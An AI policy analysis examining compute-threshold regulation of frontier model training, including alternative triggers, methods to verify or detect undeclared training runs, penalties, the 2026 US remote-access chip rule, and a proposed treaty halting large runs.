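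Laws with computation thresholds are based on the assumption that larger training runs produce more capable models. Reinforcement learning has weakened that link. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note that o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both. Epoch AI thinks the mini models probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so they may have fallen below even the EU's threshold.

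By 2025 post-training took 10% to 20% of training computation, according to estimates that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite. The EU and New York count this computation, but its share of the total can greatly understate its effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training computation would. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and 20% more on reinforcement learning. The counted total is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but on some tasks the model might perform like one trained with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

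Distillation has a similar effect, because the EU doesn't count the teacher's training toward the student's total. As teachers improve, students of the same size can learn more from them. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case, in which a large model discovers a better design and the developer uses that design to train a small model. There is no obvious rule for how much of the large model's computation should count toward the small one's total. This is becoming a practical question, since Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month.

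Computation used to run a model after training does not count toward the legal total. If the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples writes 1,000 tokens to answer a question, it uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens, it uses about 8 × 10^16 FLOP and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed. Its training total is 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP in both cases. Users can increasingly afford the longer answer. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Adding this computation to the legal total would not solve the problem, because a weak but popular chatbot could then have a higher total than a powerful model with few users.

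Training compute still tracks capability, though less closely than before. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers mostly reinvested efficiency gains in larger runs, and that post-training still seemed to need a large pre-training run to work well. They wrote that thresholds would fail completely if developers could keep improving old models with little compute, but saw no sign of this at the time. Outsiders would now struggle to notice such a shift, because the largest publicly known run has not changed since July 2025. With confidential filings, officials could at least see whether the leading runs are still growing.

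### Four ways to change the trigger

| Trigger | What a developer knows before training | What it misses | Effect on filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold that officials can move | The planned size of its run | Capable models below the threshold | Fall at each increase, then rise again |
| Threshold relative to the largest run | Its own run's size, but not its rivals' | Capable models from developers behind the leaders | Steady, at about 14 to 16 models a year |
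| Test of capability | Only a forecast of the result | Models that the tests underrate | Rise unless officials keep making the test harder |
| Size or spending of the company | Its accounts | Small developers with dangerous models | Few: perhaps five to ten US companies |

**Moving the threshold** is the smallest change, and the European Commission already has the power to do it. Erben and colleagues advise raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. On the mid-2025 list, between two and ten of the 33 models would have remained covered, depending on how many of the eight without compute estimates were above the new threshold.

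Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. Training computation is growing four- to fivefold a year, so each new threshold would have to allow for roughly a doubling before the next review. Developers could time their runs around the reviews, and a company's duties might change halfway through training. Erben and colleagues therefore want officials to publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall. Under the July FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise the thresholds, so they could use this power to exempt ordinary models but not to cover a small, capable one.

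Officials could also adjust each run's compute for the efficiency of its algorithms, which gives a measure called "effective compute". If efficiency triples each year, a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP today would count as about 10^26 at the efficiency of two years ago. This measure should track capability better, but officials would need to know how efficient each developer's algorithms are, and experts can't agree on the average.

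**A relative threshold** would rise automatically as the largest run grows. Suppose a law covers every run at least a tenth as large as the largest so far. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and the earlier developer's run of 9.6 × 10^25 qualifies. If a competitor then reveals a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 and the developer no longer has a duty, even though its plans haven't changed.

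The forecast 14 to 16 models a year would suit an office with a fixed staff. But developers keep the size of their largest runs secret, so officials would have to publish the threshold, and anyone could multiply it by ten to learn the size of the leader's run. A leading company could also influence its rivals' duties by choosing when to disclose. And if the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a new model as large as today's leader would fall outside the law in about 17 months, however dangerous it was. Dangerous capabilities may spread faster than that, since Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best openly released model was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities.

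**Capability tests** come closest to measuring what officials want to know. The Center for Data Innovation argued that the American draft rule should use performance thresholds that change with the technology, because a model trained with little computation can be more dangerous than a larger one. It added that this would make the Commerce Department more consistent, since draft guidelines from the government's own AI Safety Institute had recommended judging risk by capability. The o3-mini case supports the center's criticism.

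The proposal works badly as a trigger for notice before training, because there is no model to test yet. A developer might also have to test every model to find out whether it must file, which would cost small firms more than counting FLOP. The center itself accepts that the relationship between capability and harm can be unclear. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* considers another measure, how widely people use a model. This measure could identify biases that matter because millions of people encounter them, but a developer learns how widely a model is used only after release.

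**Entity-based triggers** apply to a company because of its size or spending, regardless of the size of any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using annual spending on AI research or computing. They compare this to finance and insurance, where American law often regulates the company rather than each product because risky products change quickly. Under such a trigger, OpenAI would have had duties for o3-mini without any argument about how to count the computing used to train it. The law could also cover risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a thief stealing a new algorithm.

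New York and the July FRONTIER Act combine company size with the 10^26 compute threshold, so if algorithms improve enough, a rich company could stay below the threshold and have no duties at all. A purely entity-based trigger would close this gap.

It can miss a small developer with a dangerous model. A threshold of $500 million a year in computing costs would have missed Anthropic in 2023, although the company now spends about 90 times as much as it did then. A fixed spending threshold also goes out of date, because it will cover more companies as AI budgets grow. And a list of companies gives officials no warning of a particular training run unless the law separately requires it.

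### Computation as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend using computation only as a first filter before tests of the model itself, because the better indicators of risk are either available only late or hard to measure. If a law requires precautions because of a model's size alone, they want the developer to be able to drop those precautions once tests show they are unnecessary.

This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too many models, provided that crossing one has few consequences. Under the American draft rule, the developer of a harmless model would only have had to do some paperwork. Under the EU's Act, crossing the threshold brings the full safety duties, which The Future Society estimated would cost nearly €1 million for a model of that size. A crude threshold therefore does more damage in Europe, so the case for raising it is stronger there.

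The defence is much weaker against the complaint that the filter misses capable models, because officials may never test a model it lets through. The Commission can designate such a model, but it has to hear about it first. An entity-based trigger would help, because officials would already be in contact with the large companies that make most of these models. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to rely less on rules based on models, not abolish them, so a law could place continuing duties on large companies and keep a compute threshold for advance notice of individual runs. Neither rule would cover a small company that built a dangerous model with little computation.

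## How false or missing declarations could be found

A developer can avoid a compute threshold legally, by getting more capability out of a smaller run, or illegally, by lying about a large one. Erben and colleagues separate two kinds of lie: a developer may understate a run that officials know about, or it may never declare the run. Officials can check for understatement mostly with documents, but to find an undeclared run they have to know where the chips are.

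### Checking a declared run

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, even a model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, to record the computation used, the training time and the known or estimated energy use, and to hand over the record on request. An official can then estimate the computation in several ways and check whether the estimates agree.

Suppose our developer wants to avoid the EU's safety duties. It has trained its 400-billion-parameter model with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, on 31,000 H100 chips for 90 days. It claims that the model uses only 40 billion parameters for each token and that it trained on 37.5 trillion tokens:

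6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3.75 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the threshold, and nothing in the sum looks wrong. But the official also asks about the hardware. Running at peak speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the chips could have performed

31,000 × 10^15 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP

The declared run would have used less than 4% of the chips' peak capacity, whereas training normally achieves 20% to 60%. The bills are also inconsistent with the declaration. A run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP needs about 6 million chip-hours at 40% of peak speed, but the cloud invoice lists 67 million. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the declared run would have used about 9 gigawatt-hours of electricity, but the site used 94.

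The true figure is almost eleven times the declared one. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between two estimates as evidence that the developer broke the rules. Smaller false declarations are harder to prove, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer that used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24 could attribute the difference to its estimation method. Number formats add to the uncertainty, since chips typically run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. However, the Commission expects providers' estimates to be accurate within 30%, so it could reasonably ask about gaps much smaller than tenfold.

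Our developer's best defence would be to claim that the chips spent most of the 90 days on other work, such as answering customers' questions. Hardware records alone can't disprove this, because they only set an upper limit on the size of the run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which the data centre keeps a register of all its jobs and must show that enough of its chip-hours went to something other than one large run. Here it would have to account for about 61 million chip-hours. A data centre that both sides trust could then repeat part of the declared work to confirm that it happened.

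Training logs would show what the chips were doing, but a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, so logs for each chip would contain too much detail for an official to review. Erben and colleagues suggest asking instead for the average number of chips in use, the share of peak speed achieved and the total running time. Reporting these figures also protects trade secrets better than using the 6ND formula, which requires the model's parameter count and the amount of training data.

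A determined developer could forge all its own records so that they matched. Records from a separate compute provider are much harder to forge, but some developers own their data centres or belong to the same group as their provider. In those cases, the electricity supplier might be the only independent source of records.

Officials could also use a model's test results to estimate how much computation its training needed. They would need no confidential information, so the method suits spot checks. But it would cast suspicion on any honest developer with unusually good algorithms, and small reasoning models have already matched much larger ones. A surprising score therefore justifies only a request for the hardware records.

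### Finding an undeclared run

An undeclared run might take place in a data centre that officials know about, or in one they don't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats these as separate problems and adds that a known data centre could contain a hidden cluster.

Officials could start looking for hidden clusters by tracking chips. If sellers had to report large sales, officials could compare those reports with a register of clusters. Suppose a company has bought 100,000 H100s and its registered sites hold 60,000. The missing 40,000 could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a week, or one of 10^26 in about ten weeks. There may be an innocent explanation, such as chips not yet installed, but officials would know which company to ask. They could also use satellite images and public announcements, such as Meta's statement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Erben and colleagues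 think secret monitoring of this kind may be best kept as a last resort, for companies that officials suspect of persistent fraud.

Compute providers can help with both problems. They already know who rents their chips, how many and for how long, because they need this for billing. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for two months is probably training a large model. Under a "know your customer" rule, providers would also have to establish who owns the customer and what it wants the chips for. This is legally difficult because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version in which developers ask their providers for records as proof of compliance. That would help honest developers show they had complied, but it wouldn't catch dishonest ones.

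A developer could also divide a run among several providers or countries, so that none of them sees the whole run. To detect this, providers would need to report customers whose usage is well below the legal threshold, and officials would need to add up the totals for each ultimate owner. Authorities in different countries would have to exchange these reports, and few have any arrangement to do so.

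Power use may reveal training even when the operator does not cooperate. The chips in a large run compute together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Chips used to answer customers' questions do not produce this rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used a technique from sonar to track the rhythm as it drifts. The method needs only a meter on the site's power supply that takes two readings a second, which an inspector could fit and seal without relying on the operator.

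In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It still detected at least 87% of runs within a day when they used the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93% to 267% more computation. If that held at full scale, our developer would need 1.9 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 9.6 × 10^25.

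These results are promising, but they come from a model of a data centre, not from readings at a real one. Other machinery with a similar cycle would also cause false alarms. The test was for training at a site that claims to be serving customers, so the method would be less useful at a site that has declared one training run and is hiding another.

Sensors closer to the chip might help there. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compared the current flowing into a chip with recordings of the declared jobs. The check worked when the recordings covered every declared job. But it couldn't distinguish hidden training from harmless undeclared work, and it raised an alarm 99.8% of the time on undeclared jobs unrelated to AI. An operator would therefore have to declare and record everything it ran, far more than any law in force requires.

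| Method | What it finds | How mature it is | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a developer's own figures | False totals | Usable now | Chips and running time; sometimes model size and data |
| Compute providers' records | Both | Technically ready, legally difficult | Who rents how much |
| Registers of clusters and chip sales | Undeclared runs | Feasible now | The size and location of a company's clusters |
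| Power meters at data centres | Undeclared runs | Tested in simulation | When a site is training |
| Whistleblowers | Both | In use | Whatever the employee knows |
| Repeating declared work | False totals | Proposed | Code and data, to whoever repeats it |
| Activity logs built into chips | Both | Not yet available | Depends on the design |

Whistleblowing is the cheapest method on this list and probably the best available today. A large run involves many engineers, and any of them could tell officials that a declaration is false. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Relying on whistleblowers alone would be unwise, because an employee may not know what the company has declared, and staff at a secret state project could face much worse than dismissal.

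### Which penalties would matter

A company deciding whether to hide a run will weigh the penalty and the chance of getting caught against what it would save. The table compares several penalties for a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, or about $27 million a day.

| Consequence | Cost to the company |
|---|---|
| New York's daily fine, for a whole year | $365,000, or 19 minutes of revenue |
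| The EU's maximum fine | About $300 million, or 11 days of revenue |
| Loss of the EU market, if it provides a fifth of revenue | $2 billion a year |
| A ban on American customers using its unregistered models, if they provide half of revenue | Up to $5 billion a year |
| Loss of access to new advanced chips | Possibly its next generation of models |

New York's daily fine is too small to affect such a company's decision, but the EU's maximum fine of about $300 million could. If evading the safety duties would save $5 million, evasion would lose money on average at that fine once the chance of getting caught exceeded 1.7% (5/300). If evasion would instead avoid a month's delay costing $82 million, the chance would have to exceed 27%. Detection therefore matters much more under a licensing law than under a registry, because developers have more to gain by hiding.

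Losing a market would hurt most companies more than any fine, and so would losing customers under the ban on unregistered models that McKernon and colleagues propose. Neither threat has much force against a model that a company keeps for its own engineers, because that model has no customers. Officials may also hesitate to withdraw a model that millions of people rely on, and a company that expects this will take the threat less seriously. The US government made such threats more believable in June, when it took two of Anthropic's models off the market.

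Losing access to chips would matter to a developer even if its model had no customers. A country can also threaten a company with this loss even if the company sells nothing there, provided that its chips depend on that country's technology.

### Control through data centres abroad

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses chips in this way. American export controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but they could legally rent the same chips in a third country. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which drafted the 2024 reporting rule, had said in 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing was not an export.

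Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

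The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take almost 13 months to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The rule therefore applies even to customers who rent far too little compute to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, which makes it harder to avoid by splitting rentals among several providers.

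Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains two other provisions that close gaps. The rule treats data centres that share resources over a network ("linked data centres") as one. It also applies when a data centre changes its use of chips it already has, so an operator can't import chips for a permitted customer and then rent them to a restricted one. Data centres that were already serving restricted customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

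BIS says it may ban exports to people involved in evasion and put new restrictions on countries that tolerate it. A data centre that wants the next generation of American chips has good reason to comply, wherever it is. This threat solves the problem of legal reach that Erben and colleagues describe for Europe, but only for a country whose technology everyone needs. It would be much weaker if data centres could buy equally good chips elsewhere.

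The rule also has a different purpose from a registry. It restricts who may use the chips, so BIS would not learn from it which models American or European developers were training. But a government could require data centres with these chips to report each customer's nationality and the size of its training runs. The rule is new, so it is not yet clear how well data centres can trace who owns their customers, or how many will try.

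### A treaty to halt the largest runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, has drafted a far more ambitious scheme. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China:

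- above 10^24 FLOP, training runs would be illegal;
- between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would need approval and monitoring;
- below 10^22 FLOP, they would be free of controls.

The treaty would combine licensing with a ban that starts at a tenth of the EU's notification threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so developers could not legally repeat even that run.

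To enforce these limits, governments would find existing chips, track new ones and forbid clusters of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, but would struggle to complete a banned one.

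Lower thresholds greatly increase the number of places to watch. The table shows how many clusters just large enough to count could be made from a million H100s:

| Scheme | Smallest cluster covered | Possible clusters | Time for such a cluster to perform 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| US draft reporting rule, 2024 | About 100,000 chips | 10 | 3 days |
| US remote-access rule, 2026 | About 750 chips | 1,300 | 13 months |
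| Draft treaty | 17 chips | 59,000 | 47 years |

The real numbers would be much lower, because most chips are in large data centres. But inspectors would also have to look for small clusters, and 17 chips fit in an ordinary office building.

The problem would also grow as training became more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, the cluster size that inspectors must watch would fall at the same rate, from sixteen chips to about five after one year and two after two. By the third year, a single H100 would be over the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. They therefore propose banning research that makes training more efficient. They would enforce the ban through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, and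 estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Neither the United States nor China would trust the other to declare all its chips, so both would need their own means of checking, and inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Even with perfect inspection, a government that openly withdrew could start a large run quickly, because the treaty lets countries keep their chips, and the others would have little time to respond.

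The objection about state power is at least as serious. The treaty would have governments concentrate AI hardware in monitored sites, approve medium-sized runs and track researchers, all of which an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and they suggest narrow powers, transparency and joint control by several countries.

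That reply is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. For anyone else, the treaty would create certain and immediate dangers to civil liberties to prevent a speculative danger from AI. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because few people have a private use for enriched uranium, while many companies and universities have ordinary uses for 17 chips.

An international register of large runs would be much less intrusive, because it could keep a high threshold and exempt small clusters. Countries could probably agree to measure runs by training computation, since Heim and Koessler note that an early draft of a Chinese AI law used it as one criterion for "critical" AI. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add the bans later. Governments could adopt only the first stage, although one that opposes the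 bans might refuse to register anything for fear that registration would lead to them.
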